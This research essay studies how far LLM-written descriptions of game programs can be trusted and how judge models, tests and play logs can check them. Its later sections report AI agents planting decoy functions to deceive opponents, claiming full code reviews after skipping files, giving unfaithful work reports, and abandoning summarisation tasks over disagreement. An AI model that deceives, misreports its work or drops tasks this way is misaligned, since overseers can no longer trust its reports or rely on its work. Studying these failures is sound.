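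| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini, step by step | 80.1% | 78.4% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini, yes or no only | 49.4% | 46.5% | 46.5% |

Reasoning affected accuracy much more than names did. GPT-4o Mini was right about half the time when it could answer only yes or no, and 80% of the time when the prompt told it to think step by step first. Scrambling every name lowered o4-mini's accuracy by only 3.4 points, or about eight programs.

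The models did significantly worse on the 85 programs that use chance than on the other 154, perhaps partly because the answer for such a program can change from one run to the next. A program that defects at random in one round out of ten, for example, will still cooperate in every round of 35% of ten-round matches. A judge would have the same trouble with a game program that picks its targets at random.

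A claim about retreating could be easier to judge than SPARC's question if the judge only has to find a health test, but much harder if the judge has to work out whether the program ever reaches that test. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published SPARC scores for newer ones.

### From one claim to a whole description

If a judge is right about 88% of claims and its errors are independent, the chance that it judges all five claims in a description correctly is 0.88^5, or about 53%. The errors probably aren't independent, because a judge that misreads the targeting code will get several claims about targets wrong at once. If it always got either all five right or all five wrong, the chance would be 88%, so the real figure is probably between 53% and 88%.

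False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose 10 claims out of 100 are false, and the judge is right about 88% of the false claims and 88% of the true ones. It will flag 8.8 of the false claims, but also 10.8 of the 90 true ones, so only about 45% of the claims it flags are false.

The judge is still useful. Only 1.2 of the 80.4 claims it passes (1.5%) are false. A person who checked only the flagged claims would look at about 20 instead of 100 and still find nearly nine of the ten errors. But SPARC reports only overall accuracy, which doesn't show whether a judge is equally good at recognising true and false claims.

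### Judges from 2026

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) reports the two kinds of error separately for ordinary software. Six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, read short Python and Java programs and decided whether each one met a written requirement. They accepted only about 1% of the 612 buggy programs. They rejected 10.6% of the 424 supposedly correct programs when the prompt asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when it also asked for an explanation and a fix.

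Many of those rejections were justified. Farrag looked for inputs that would break the "correct" programs and found 79 programs that failed on inputs the requirement allowed. With corrected labels, the false rejection rates fell to 3.7% and 5.9%. These rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag searched mainly among programs the models had rejected.

Some of the bad labels arose because the tests for part of the benchmark defined checks but never ran them. Every program that loaded therefore passed, including 252 buggy ones.

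Farrag's corrected rates give a much better picture than the 88% example. These are the expected results for 100 claims of which 10 are false, on the assumption that a judge would do as well on strategy claims as on Farrag's programs:

| Judge | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 88% of the time either way | 8.8 | 10.8 | 45% |
| Farrag's models, verdict only | 9.9 | 3.3 | 75% |
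| Farrag's models, with explanation and fix | 9.9 | 5.3 | 65% |

At the verdict-only rates, a judge would get all five claims in a description right about 84% of the time, assuming its errors are independent.

Models seem to have improved. In Jin and Chen's *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), five earlier models rejected an average of 60.7% of the programs labelled correct when they also had to explain and fix the code. When Farrag repeated the experiment with newer models and the same scoring, they rejected 20.3%, although the settings had also changed. Stronger models also raise fewer false alarms. On the uncorrected labels and with the longer prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the correct programs, compared with 18.6% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

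Asking for an explanation produces more false alarms, but it gives a person something to check. When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, other models judged that their explanations identified the planted bug 99.5% of the time. A judge that flags a claim about retreating could likewise point to the line that stops the retreat rule from running, which a reader could confirm in a minute.

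Asking the same model again helps less. Farrag reran 167 of the checks in which the model had rejected a supposedly correct program, and only 28 became acceptances. Repeated verdicts from one model are therefore far from independent, and a majority vote among them would keep many of the same mistakes.

Letting a judge run code doesn't guarantee a proper test either. Farrag gave OpenAI's Codex agent, which used GPT-6.2 Astra, permission to run Python while it reviewed 300 programs. The agent accepted none of the buggy programs but rejected 18.2% of those labelled correct. It used commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of these it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only that. Anyone using a judge to test a retreat rule should make sure it runs the submitted program.

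It is unclear how far these results carry over to strategy descriptions. Farrag's programs were short, self-contained functions with precise requirements. A judge of a real-time strategy program has to read far more code and notice when something is missing.

### Names and comments that repeat the description

The model that writes a strategy description usually also writes the program's comments and function names, so a judge might mistakenly take them as confirmation of the description. In the constructed program, the comment above the unreachable rule repeats the description's false claim about retreating.

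Removing the names had very little effect in SPARC, which seems to make this less worrying. But those names were mostly accurate, so removing them mostly took away hints. SPARC didn't test false names, which would point the judge towards the wrong answer.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, tested both on ordinary software. They took a function and replaced its names either with neutral labels such as `var0` or with names from an unrelated function. The code did the same thing in every version. They then had models choose between a correct description and a description of the unrelated function, so guessing would score 50%:

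| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| LLaMA3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

For the three stronger models, neutral names made almost no difference, which agrees with SPARC. Misleading names led them to the wrong description in roughly a quarter of cases.

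The effect nearly disappeared when a few lines of code were enough to answer the question. Shen and colleagues asked models for the type of a variable, such as number or text, in code where the surrounding operations determined the type. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% with the original name and 84.9% with a misleading one. So it may be safer to ask a judge a narrow question, such as "under what conditions does this program order a unit to move away from an enemy?", than to ask whether the whole description matches the code.

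Comments in the code can also sway a model that is judging it. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) had models judge solutions to programming problems before and after adding a comment. With the comment "correct code" at the top, the share of wrong Python programs that GPT-4o caught fell from 63% to 51%. Comments that described a different task made GPT-4o reject more correct programs, and its accuracy on correct Java programs fell from 86.5% to 59.8%. *CodeCrash* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o worked through a function correctly, then accepted a false comment that contradicted its reasoning.

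Moon and colleagues also added functions that the program never called, much like an unused retreat function in game-playing code. With eight such functions added, Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 47% of wrong programs, down from 64%. Asking the model to write test cases before judging reduced some of these effects but didn't remove them, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered code.

All the models in these experiments are old, and current ones may be harder to mislead, but the precautions take little work. Before the judge reads a program, a script can delete the comments, remove functions that nothing calls and give the remaining functions neutral names. Game commands such as `attack` can keep their names because the game fixes what they do. SPARC suggests that these changes would lower a capable judge's accuracy by only a few points. The script wouldn't catch a retreat rule that never runs because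 it sits below a `return`, so the judge would still have to follow the order of the instructions.

It also helps to have the judge state what the code does before it sees the description. An example from Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner shows why. They had a model write programs for a coin-collecting game. The instructions allowed the model to deceive its opponent, which could read the code. One plan included a decoy function named `naive_greedy_move` and a comment describing the method as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The program they print looks one move ahead, as planned, but it has neither the decoy nor the comment. The coding prompt had forbidden comments, which explains the missing comment but not the missing decoy.

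The same plan listed three rules for choosing between equally good moves, but the program has none of them and keeps the first of the best moves it finds. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave GPT-4o both the plan and the code and used it to label the features of such programs, including attempts to mislead. A model that sees both could easily label a program as containing a decoy that exists only in the plan.

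### Mismatches in real documentation

Judges do much worse on the documentation of real software projects. For *CASCADE*, Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026) collected 71 Java methods whose developers had later corrected the documentation because it didn't match the code, along with 814 methods whose documentation was probably right. They asked GPT-4.1 mini whether each method's documentation matched its code, using several versions of the question.

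When 10% of the methods had a mismatch, only 10% to 20% of the model's flags were right, depending on the question. Random flagging would be right 10% of the time, so this was little better than the text-similarity scores in the pull-request study. The model found 67% of the mismatches when asked whether code and documentation were consistent, and 54% when asked whether there was an inconsistency. With the first wording, it often flagged both the mismatch and the corrected version, which suggests that something other than the mismatch triggered the flags.

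In one case, the documentation described a text search as ignoring capital letters, but the search was case-sensitive. The comparison was several function calls away, outside the code shown to the model, and the model usually missed the error. A missing tactic in a game program could go undetected in the same way if `chooseTarget` calls `rankEnemies`, which calls a third function that never distinguishes workers from soldiers.

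GPT-4.1 mini is a small model from 2025, which may explain much of the gap between these results and Farrag's. The material was also harder, because real methods depend on other code and real documentation is often vague. A long strategy program with a loosely worded description is probably closer to these projects than to Farrag's short functions.

Kiecker and colleagues had more success when the model wrote tests instead of giving verdicts. Their tool, CASCADE, works in these steps:

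1. A model reads the documentation and writes tests for the behaviour it describes.
2. The tool runs the tests on the existing code.
3. If any test fails, a model writes new code from the documentation alone, much as in the reconstruction test.
4. The tool runs the same tests on the new code.
5. It reports a mismatch only if the new code passes a test that the old code failed, and fails none that the old code passed.

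The new code guards against bad tests. Suppose a model reads "units retreat below 40% health" and writes a test that places a unit with 39% health in a corner and checks that it moves away. The unit has nowhere to go, so the original program and a new program with a working retreat rule both fail, and CASCADE would discard the test.

When half the methods had mismatches, 88% of CASCADE's reports were right. That fell to 39% when only one method in ten had a mismatch, which was still about twice as good as the best plain question. But CASCADE found only 21% of the mismatches. Without the new code as a safeguard, it found 59% but raised many more false alarms. A report from a tool like this is therefore worth attention, but the absence of a report is only weak evidence that a description is true.

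*METAMON* (2025) records what a program does in automatically generated tests, then asks a language model whether the documentation matches, rewording the question to catch answers that change with the phrasing. The model only has to compare a sentence with a recorded result, not predict the program's behaviour. For a game program, it could compare the retreat claim with a log entry in which a unit at 32% health received an order to attack.

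### Writing a new description from game records

A model can also write a new description from records of play, without seeing the code or the original description. Someone can then compare the new description with the original. The records contain no comments or function names that could mislead the model.

In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) developed a method for doing this and applied it to seven agents in small grid worlds with keys, doors and obstacles. Most of the agents were neural networks trained by trial and error, so they had no readable strategy code to compare with the results.

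Each agent played 50 episodes. At every step, fixed rules turned what the agent could see and what it did into plain English, such as "move forward". GPT-4 Turbo then read these records and wrote ten summaries of the agent's behaviour. The researchers chose one that was fairly typical of the ten, to avoid using an unusual result.

Six graduate students who worked on similar agents checked the summaries, three per agent. They watched about two minutes of play and wrote their own descriptions. On average, the model's summaries covered 81% of the points the students had made, and the students agreed with 82% of the points in the summaries, with partial matches counted as half. All three students assigned to one agent rejected the claim that it "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". Records of movement can show that an agent avoids walls, but not that it checks for them.

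In a separate study with 192 participants, people who read a summary picked out the right agent from three videos about as well as people who watched a highlights video. Three-quarters preferred the text for understanding an agent, but people could also prefer a summary that is false.

With an error rate of nearly one point in five, the new description is too unreliable to trust over the original, but disagreements between the two show which behaviors to check. If units retreat below 40% health in the original but damaged units attack until they die in the new one, someone should check the log or set up a position to test it. If the new description doesn't mention retreating, it could be that the program never retreats, that no unit was badly hurt, or that the model left it out.

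The method can only find what the records include. If the rules that turn play into text leave out health, no model can recover a 40% health threshold from the records. Rahmani and colleagues found that written summaries of play tended to leave out this kind of detail even when the records included it.

Length is another obstacle. One of the grid-world agents took about 20 steps per episode, or roughly 1,000 steps over 50 episodes. A single LLM Skirmish match can last 2,000 frames, so a player with ten units could issue 20,000 orders. Someone would have to select the parts worth reading, such as the moments just after a unit takes damage. To check a claim about harassment, they would need a different selection, such as every attack on a worker and the position of the nearest soldier at the time.

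## Why stated tactics go missing

A test can show that units never retreat when the description says they do, but it can't show why. There are at least five possible explanations:

- The model planned the retreat but never coded it.
- The model coded the retreat with an error that stops it from working.
- The model coded it correctly, then removed or broke it in a later edit and left the text as it was.
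- The model described what a good program usually does instead of what its own program does.
- The model meant to mislead the reader.

More than one of these reasons can apply to the same program. A reader may be able to spot an error in the finished code, but needs the plan, earlier versions of the code or further experiments with the model to identify the other reasons.

### Omissions, errors and old text

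The easiest way to separate the first three explanations is to run the same test on every saved version of the program. These invented results show how often units retreat in 50 staged positions where the description says they should:

| What happened | First version | Second version | Final version | Retreat rule in the final code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never coded | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Coded with an error | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
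| Removed in a later edit | 50 | 50 | 0 | No |
| Broken by a later edit | 50 | 50 | 0 | Yes |

The code's history can't distinguish an ordinary omission from a model describing a typical strategy or trying to mislead, because all three fit the first row. Knowing when the description was written helps a little. If the retreat appears in a plan written before the code, the model may simply have left it out of the code. An omission is less likely if the retreat appears only in a summary written afterwards, although the model could have planned it in reasoning that nobody saved.

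Ordinary omissions should be more common when a plan contains many tactics or vague ones, and the model should usually be able to code the missing tactic when asked for that tactic alone. *RL-LLM-DT* (2024) describes a system in which one model repeatedly refines a written tactic and another turns it into Python. The tactics grew more intricate and sometimes more ambiguous, but the second model kept producing programs that ran. The paper treats this as a sign of robustness, but it could equally mean that the model was guessing more. The second model also once added a protective move that wasn't in the tactic, so it was filling gaps itself.

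If a tactic is missing because of a coding error, a small repair should restore it. *SMAC-R1* (Deng, Ma and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the LLM-SMAC paper on StarCraft battles, gives an example. The kiting code told units to move directly away from the closest enemy, but on small maps they got stuck at the edge. The retreat rule ran but didn't help until the model rewrote it to recalculate the direction as the battle went on.

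Tactics can also interfere with each other, even if each is correct on its own. In the same system, one tactic ordered every unit to attack the weakest enemy, another ordered units to fall back, and a third could send them forward, so a unit might receive an attack order and two movement orders at once. To find this fault, a tester would have to switch off the attack and advance tactics and see whether the units start retreating.

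A single program can omit one stated tactic and implement another wrongly. The coin-collecting program that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner print omits the tie-breaking rules listed in its plan. It does include the main tactic, predicting the opponent's next move and choosing the best reply, but the prediction appears to be wrong. According to the plan, the opponent normally heads for the coin of its own colour. To make its prediction, the program swaps the two players' positions but not their coins, so the simulated opponent normally heads for the other coin. The plan's code sketch contains the same faulty call, which the coding step probably copied. It would therefore be accurate to describe the code as predicting the opponent's move, but not as having the "perfect one-step look-ahead" claimed in the plan.

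### Whether a critic can notice a missing tactic

LLM-SMAC's critic decides after each round of battles whether the plan or the code needs more work. It could catch a planned tactic that is missing from the code, but only if it receives the plan, and the papers are unclear about whether it does. In the 2026 version, Deng and colleagues list crash reports, win rates, scores and damage figures as the critic's input, and the critic's sample comments show that it also receives the code. In the 2024 version, the main text and the formula include only the code and the results, but a diagram caption adds the strategy.

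Without the plan, the critic can't tell that a planned retreat is missing unless a comment or function name mentions one. It might still recommend a retreat because too many hurt units are dying, but it wouldn't know that the plan already included one.

Given the plan, the critic could compare it with the code, but its task is to explain the result of the battle. If the program wins without the planned retreat, the critic has no reason to look for one. In the map-edge example, the critic did conclude that the strategy was sound and the code too simple, but that program had a retreat that visibly failed, which is easier to notice than a missing one. Neither version of the paper reports a test of whether the critic flags the omission when a planned tactic is deleted from the code.

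The planner can also learn the wrong lesson from an omission. In the 2024 version, it keeps a score for each tactic and updates it after every round of test battles:

new score = (old score × times used + latest result) ÷ (times used + 1)

Suppose kiting has averaged 0.5 over four uses. The planner chooses it again, the coding model leaves it out, and the program wins every battle, for a result of 1. Kiting's score rises to (0.5 × 4 + 1) ÷ 5 = 0.6, although no unit kited. The higher score makes the planner more likely to recommend kiting again.

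Deng and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write the programs. A reply scored −1 if it contained no valid script, −0.5 if the script crashed, and otherwise the script's win rate, from 0 to 1. The replies included a strategy too, but they lost no points if the script did not match it, so the training did not directly reward accurate descriptions.

A better critic would receive the plan, identify the lines of code that carry out each tactic, and only then see the win rate. It could misread the code, as any judge model can, but it would be checking for missing tactics.

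### Descriptions of a typical strategy

Guides to strategy games often recommend pulling back hurt units, so a model can write "units retreat when hurt" without looking at the code and often be right. If false claims arise this way, most should be about well-known tactics, and the description should change little when the code changes.

A tester could take ten programs with a working retreat rule, make a copy of each with the rule removed, strip comments and revealing names from all 20, and have the model describe them. If the model reports a retreat in nine originals and two copies, its descriptions depend heavily on the code. If it reports a retreat in nine originals and eight copies, it is mostly describing what such programs usually do.

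Nobody seems to have run this test on game programs, and the existing evidence is indirect. The unsupported explanations of losses in CodeClash fit the idea that models fill gaps with something plausible, but those explanations were about matches, not code. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games*, Nair and Karim (2026) had a small model, Mistral 7B, choose one of four tactics for a squad every five seconds. In 83.8% of 2,430 choices it decided to surround the opponent, whatever the opponent's type, and this backfired against an aggressive one. So a model can settle on a stock answer that ignores the situation. But Mistral 7B is far weaker than current models, and it was choosing tactics rather than describing a program.

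It is hard to tell from a finished program why a stated tactic is missing. In the poker program with the "bravery" header that Hennes and colleagues printed, the model may have written a typical-sounding poker strategy, or it may have planned a bravery setting and then coded something else. An earlier draft that contained the setting would support the second explanation, but they printed only the finished program.

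### Stated decisions and actual moves in poker

Two studies from 2026 examine where models' actions in games differ from their words. In both, the model chooses each move itself instead of writing a program, so neither study measures how often programs match their descriptions. They are still useful because they distinguish between failures that look the same to an observer.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) separates the question of whether a model makes the move it has decided on from whether that decision follows from its reasoning. To test the first, Wang had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner each play 200 hands of Texas Hold'em poker, with four copies of the same model at the table under different instructions. One copy had to reason step by step, state its decision on a labelled line, and then give its move in a format the game could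 read.

Wang compared the move with the decision in two ways. One used the labelled line. The other used a simple script that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise":

| Model | Mismatches, labelled line | Mismatches, phrase search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.8% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1.4% | Too few usable replies |

The models nearly always made the move they had decided on. The phrase search gave much higher mismatch figures because a model often mentions several moves before choosing one, and the search picked the wrong one.

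For the second question, Wang had Claude Haiku 4.5 play another 150 hands and write down four things each time: its estimated chance of winning, the pot odds, the rule for choosing a move, and its decision. The pot odds compare the cost of staying in with what there is to win:

pot odds = cost to call ÷ (pot + cost to call)

If it costs 10 chips to call and the pot holds 50, the pot odds are 10 ÷ 60, or 0.167. The prompt's rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. Wang estimated the true chance of winning with 500 simulations per decision and used the same kind of rule to find a reference move.

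Haiku's move matched the reference in 62.1% of 1,928 decisions. Wang could classify 653 of the errors. In 37.8% of them, Haiku's estimate of its chance of winning was off by more than 0.15, and another 28.8% were close decisions. In the remaining 33.4%, its estimates were reasonable and it stated the rule correctly, but its decision broke the rule. For example, it estimated its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, for which the rule requires a raise, but it called on the grounds that the hand was only marginally strong.

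Errors of this last kind made up 11.3% of all Haiku's decisions but only 3.1% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. Their rate therefore varies between models, and a stronger model may make few of them.

All but one of Haiku's 218 rule-breaking decisions were more cautious than the rule required. Wang argues that arithmetic errors would make some decisions too bold and others too cautious, so the cause must be caution. I think this inference is weaker than it looks, because a raise is the boldest move available and any departure from it counts as cautious. The rule also requires a raise very often. When staying in costs nothing, the pot odds are 0, and the rule requires a raise whenever the chance of winning is above 5%.

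A follow-up experiment provides better evidence. When the prompt told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats about the hand, rule-breaking fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. Haiku could evidently have followed the rule more often than it first did. Breaking the rule may also have been reasonable, since such a simple rule isn't always good poker.

### What carries over from poker to programs

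The very low mismatch rate between decisions and moves probably doesn't carry over to programs. In Wang's experiment, the model only had to repeat a word such as "call" a line or so later. To implement a plan, a model may have to turn one sentence into dozens of lines of code that work together, which leaves far more room for omissions and errors.

Second thoughts during play can't explain a program's missing tactics either. A program with the line `if equity > pot_odds + 0.05: raise_bet()` will raise every time it reaches that line and the condition holds, however weak the hand looks. But a model could become cautious while writing the code and add a condition that the hand must also be strong. The tactic would then be in the program but would rarely run. If such caution explains missing tactics, risky ones should go missing more often. For example, harassment, which sends units into enemy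 territory, should be missing more often than retreat. Counting which planned tactics are absent from a large set of programs would test this.

A careless checker could make the same mistake as the phrase search. If a model writes "we could raid the workers, but it is safer to defend", the checker could record a claim about harassment that the model never made. Some tactics that seem to be missing from the code may therefore be ones the model considered and rejected. Having the model list its final tactics on separate, labelled lines would avoid most of these errors.

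### Information that models don't report or use

In the other study, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) examined whether a model has useful information that it fails to report or act on. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, whose internal activity researchers can inspect. The models played a repeated two-action game against an opponent with fixed habits, a simplified form of poker, and The Chameleon, a party game in which one player doesn't know the secret word and tries to blend in.

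Each game has hidden facts, such as an opponent's card or how often the opponent chooses each action. The researchers asked the models about these facts directly. They also trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts a hidden fact from the model's internal activity just before it chooses a move. They call the probe's prediction the model's "internal belief", meaning only information the probe can extract.

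The models' internal beliefs were more accurate than their own answers in four of five tests. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers used a cruder method instead of a trained probe. Accuracy fell when a model had to combine several steps. The larger models' internal beliefs about which of two types of opponent they faced were correct more than 75% of the time when the inference took one step, but less than 65% of the time when it took two.

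The models also made poor use of the information. In the repeated game, choosing the best reply to the model's internal belief would have earned more than its actual play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B covered only 34.4% of the distance between random and best possible play. One reason was a bias towards the letter A. The model often gave the best action a probability above 90% when it was labelled A, but was much less likely to choose it when it was labelled B.

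The probe learned from thousands of games labeled with the right answers, so it may extract information that the model never uses. This is a fair reason not to call the information a belief. It doesn't account for the poor play, though, because the models also earned less than they would have by choosing the best reply to their own stated answers.

Newer models did better. GPT-5.4 mini earned about as much as the best reply to its stated belief would have earned when it had two actions to choose from, but it again earned less when it had three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing before answering, gave more accurate answers in almost every test and showed little bias towards a letter.

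Writing a program should prevent some of these failures. Code that calculates each action's expected payoff and takes the highest won't pick an action because of its label. But the model could still fail to use what it stated earlier in the process, when it writes the code. When Sobotka and colleagues put a model's internal belief into its prompt, its moves changed a great deal but its payoffs didn't reliably improve. A plan in the prompt may likewise influence a program without ensuring that the model codes every tactic.

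Probes could also help explain false summaries. Researchers could train a probe on a model's internal activity as it reads programs with working and broken retreat rules. If the probe can distinguish the two kinds of program while the model describes both as retreating, the model had information that its summary didn't reflect. That would make a simple misreading of the code less likely, but it wouldn't show whether the model was giving a stock description or trying to deceive.

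### Deliberate mismatch

A false description is deceptive only if the model wrote it to mislead someone. In the most relevant experiment, by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, players could read each other's programs and so had a reason to disguise them. Two agents based on Kimi K2 played ten rounds against each other, and the researchers repeated each pairing ten times. In every round, each agent read the opponent's program from the previous round, then wrote a plan, and then a program.

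Each agent had one of three goals. The first was to maximise its score, and the second was to do so cooperatively and without deceiving anyone. The third was also to maximise its score, but the agent could mislead the opponent, through the program's logic or its presentation, wherever this was useful. GPT-4o then labelled the programs, using "feint" for those that seemed designed mainly to mislead the opponent, "perhaps with mismatched comments or logic". Only agents with the third goal used feints with any significant frequency.

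For these feints, the prompt told the agents to describe any deception openly in the plan, so that the coding step could carry it out without revealing it. The opponent saw only the code. In the coin-collecting program, the plan called for bland function names to hide the look-ahead, and the program does use one of them, `score_after`. The missing tie-breaking rules can't have been part of the deception, because an opponent who never reads the plan doesn't expect them. Even when a model has permission to deceive, an ordinary omission can better explain a mismatch between its plan and its code.

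The labels themselves are also uncertain, because GPT-4o saw the plans too and may have counted feints that never reached the code.

More importantly, deception on instruction isn't evidence that models deceive without it. The prompt suggested deception and allowed it, so an agent that deceived was acting on the prompt. If a model writes a program with a bug when asked to, that shows it can write bugs, but not how often it does so by accident or on its own initiative. The feints likewise show that a model can plan a misleading program, which is necessary for unprompted deception but far from sufficient.

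The agents told only to maximise their score rarely used feints, even though they had the same opponents and the same reason to disguise their programs. This is evidence against unprompted deception, at least for this model and these games. The evidence is mild because these agents may have had little to gain from deceiving, since the agents with permission to deceive didn't do much better than their opponents.

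Researchers could test for unprompted deception by varying who will read the description, without mentioning deception in the prompt. Suppose a model makes false claims in 10% of its descriptions, whether the reader is a teammate who will maintain the program or an opponent. Carelessness could explain that. But if the rate for opponents rose to 40%, with the same programs and the same amount of time to describe them, carelessness alone would not explain the increase.

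The model's written reasoning could provide more direct evidence. If the reasoning includes a statement that the retreat doesn't work, and the model then describes the retreat as working, a misreading of the code is no longer a good explanation. Researchers would still have to check that the model hadn't written the description while planning to fix the retreat, then run out of time.

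## What a mismatch says about trusting a model's other reports on itself

If a language model misdescribes its own game-playing program, there is reason to wonder whether its other reports on itself are accurate. Models also tell users that a job is finished, explain how they reached an answer, and promise to follow rules. Many of these reports are harder to check than a description of a program.

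### The argument from code to other self-reports

A model is well placed to describe its program accurately, because it can read the complete code and usually wrote it only minutes before. People can catch a false claim by reading the program or running a match, and developers can use the same checks to train the model not to make such errors. Nobody can easily check a model's report that it is confident, or that it chose a tactic because of the map. The argument is that a model that makes false claims about its code probably makes at least as many in reports that people can't easily check.

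Reports about a model's own welfare are an extreme case because there is no code to check them against. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes automated interviews about the model's circumstances, in which Mythos 5.1 rated its own state very consistently. Yet its most common concern was that its self-reports might not be valid, because it might answer positively only as a result of training. Repeating the interviews can't settle this. A model could also describe a non-existent retreat rule in the same words ten times, but reading its code would expose the error.

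The best reply is that describing a program isn't self-knowledge. A plan is a proposal for code that doesn't exist yet, and a summary is a reading of code that anyone else could read. A model that overlooks a `return` above the retreat rule has misread some code, and it could make the same mistake with someone else's program. Its other reports on itself may still be accurate, just as a programmer who forgets what a function does may still know that they are tired.

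Consistent with this reply, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* distinguishes false reports of work from invented facts, from explanations that omit what drove an answer, and from agreement with whatever the user thinks. These errors can differ in their subject, in what provokes them, and in the evidence that would expose them. But this classification doesn't show that a model prone to one of them is no more prone to the others than other models are.

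If the reply is right that false descriptions of code reveal nothing about a model's other self-reports, then accurate descriptions give no reason to trust those reports either. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI accepts a similar limit on its own alignment tests, cautioning that seeing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

A mismatch could still be linked to the reliability of a model's other reports on itself, for a reason that doesn't involve introspection. If training rewards a model for sounding confident and making its work seem finished, the model might exaggerate in what it says about its code, its tests and its reasons alike. A mismatch would then be evidence about how the model reports things in general, however well it knows itself. The researchers who studied overclaiming suggest that training may reward the appearance of completion, although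 they didn't test this.

### Experiments that could decide between them

An experiment could ask two models to describe their own programs and each other's, with comments removed and no record of who wrote each one. If each model made as many errors about its own programs as about the other's, that would suggest it describes its own code by reading it, as it would any other code.

To find out whether models that make one of these errors also tend to make the other, researchers would need a self-report they can check. They could add a hint to some questions, confirm that it changes a model's answers, and count how often the model's explanation omits it. They would then compare this rate with the rate of false claims in the model's strategy descriptions, across many models. More capable models might do better on both, so researchers should compare models that read other people's code equally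 well. The argument gains support if, among these, the models that misdescribe their own programs more often also omit the hint more often, and the reply gains support if the two rates are unrelated.

A more direct test would be to train one copy of a model to describe programs accurately, leave another copy alone, and compare how accurately the two report the hints they used and the work they left unfinished. Better reports from the trained copy would suggest that the different kinds of misreporting have a common cause. Nobody seems to have run any of these experiments with game programs.

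### Reports of finished work

Measured rates of false reports about finished work range from under 1% to well over a third, mostly because researchers count different things. Anthropic ran a classifier over training episodes to find final reports that contradicted what the model had done. In a set of environments shared with earlier models, the classifier flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's episodes, compared with 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

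*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* holds agents to a much stricter standard. The researchers compared 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents with the records of the work. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%).

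Most individual claims were still faithful. The researchers also tested automatic detectors on 2,356 claims from these reports, and the detectors' published error rates imply that about 480 of the claims, or one in five, were unfaithful. Of the 162 reports with an unfaithful claim, 100 had two or more, so a reader who finds one in a report can expect to find another.

The measure closest to a strategy description is the rate of dishonest code summaries. Digital Applied (2026), a company that reviewed Anthropic's earlier system card for Claude Fable 5, reports a rate of 4.6% for that model and 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. The drop is large enough that a rate measured on one model may be far off for the next. Sonnet 4.6 also had the 0.46% rate on training episodes, so a single figure means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

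False reports matter more when they hide bad work. These are the shares of planted defects that agents missed in the overclaiming study's file reviews, where a file counted as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model:

| What the agent did and reported | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 58.2% |
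| Skipped files and admitted it | 76.8% |

The agents that admitted the gap missed the most defects, but their users knew the review was incomplete. Someone who judged the agents only by the number of defects found would rank the honest ones last.

### Stated reasons

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested whether models faithfully summarise documents they disagree with. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents that differed only in the central claim. For example, one document might report that a large study found a treatment safe, and the other that the study found it harmful. The model only had to summarise what the document said. Because nothing else differed, a consistent difference in faithfulness between the two versions had to come from the claim.

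All the models were less faithful to claims they disagreed with. The gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points when models summarised directly, and was widest for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the worst cases, a model reported the opposite of the document's claim without indicating that it had changed anything.

The researchers also had models reason in writing before summarising, which shows whether the stated reasoning reveals the cause of a change. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss only the structure or style of the summary and then change the claim. The truth of the claim had affected the result, but GPT-4o never mentioned it in its reasoning. Sonnet 4.6 more often argued that the document was misinformation and then declined to report it. Zahraei and colleagues consider this especially dangerous because the reasoning looks responsible while the model abandons its task. However,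 for a reader who wants to know why the summary changed, this reasoning is much more useful than reasoning that omits the cause.

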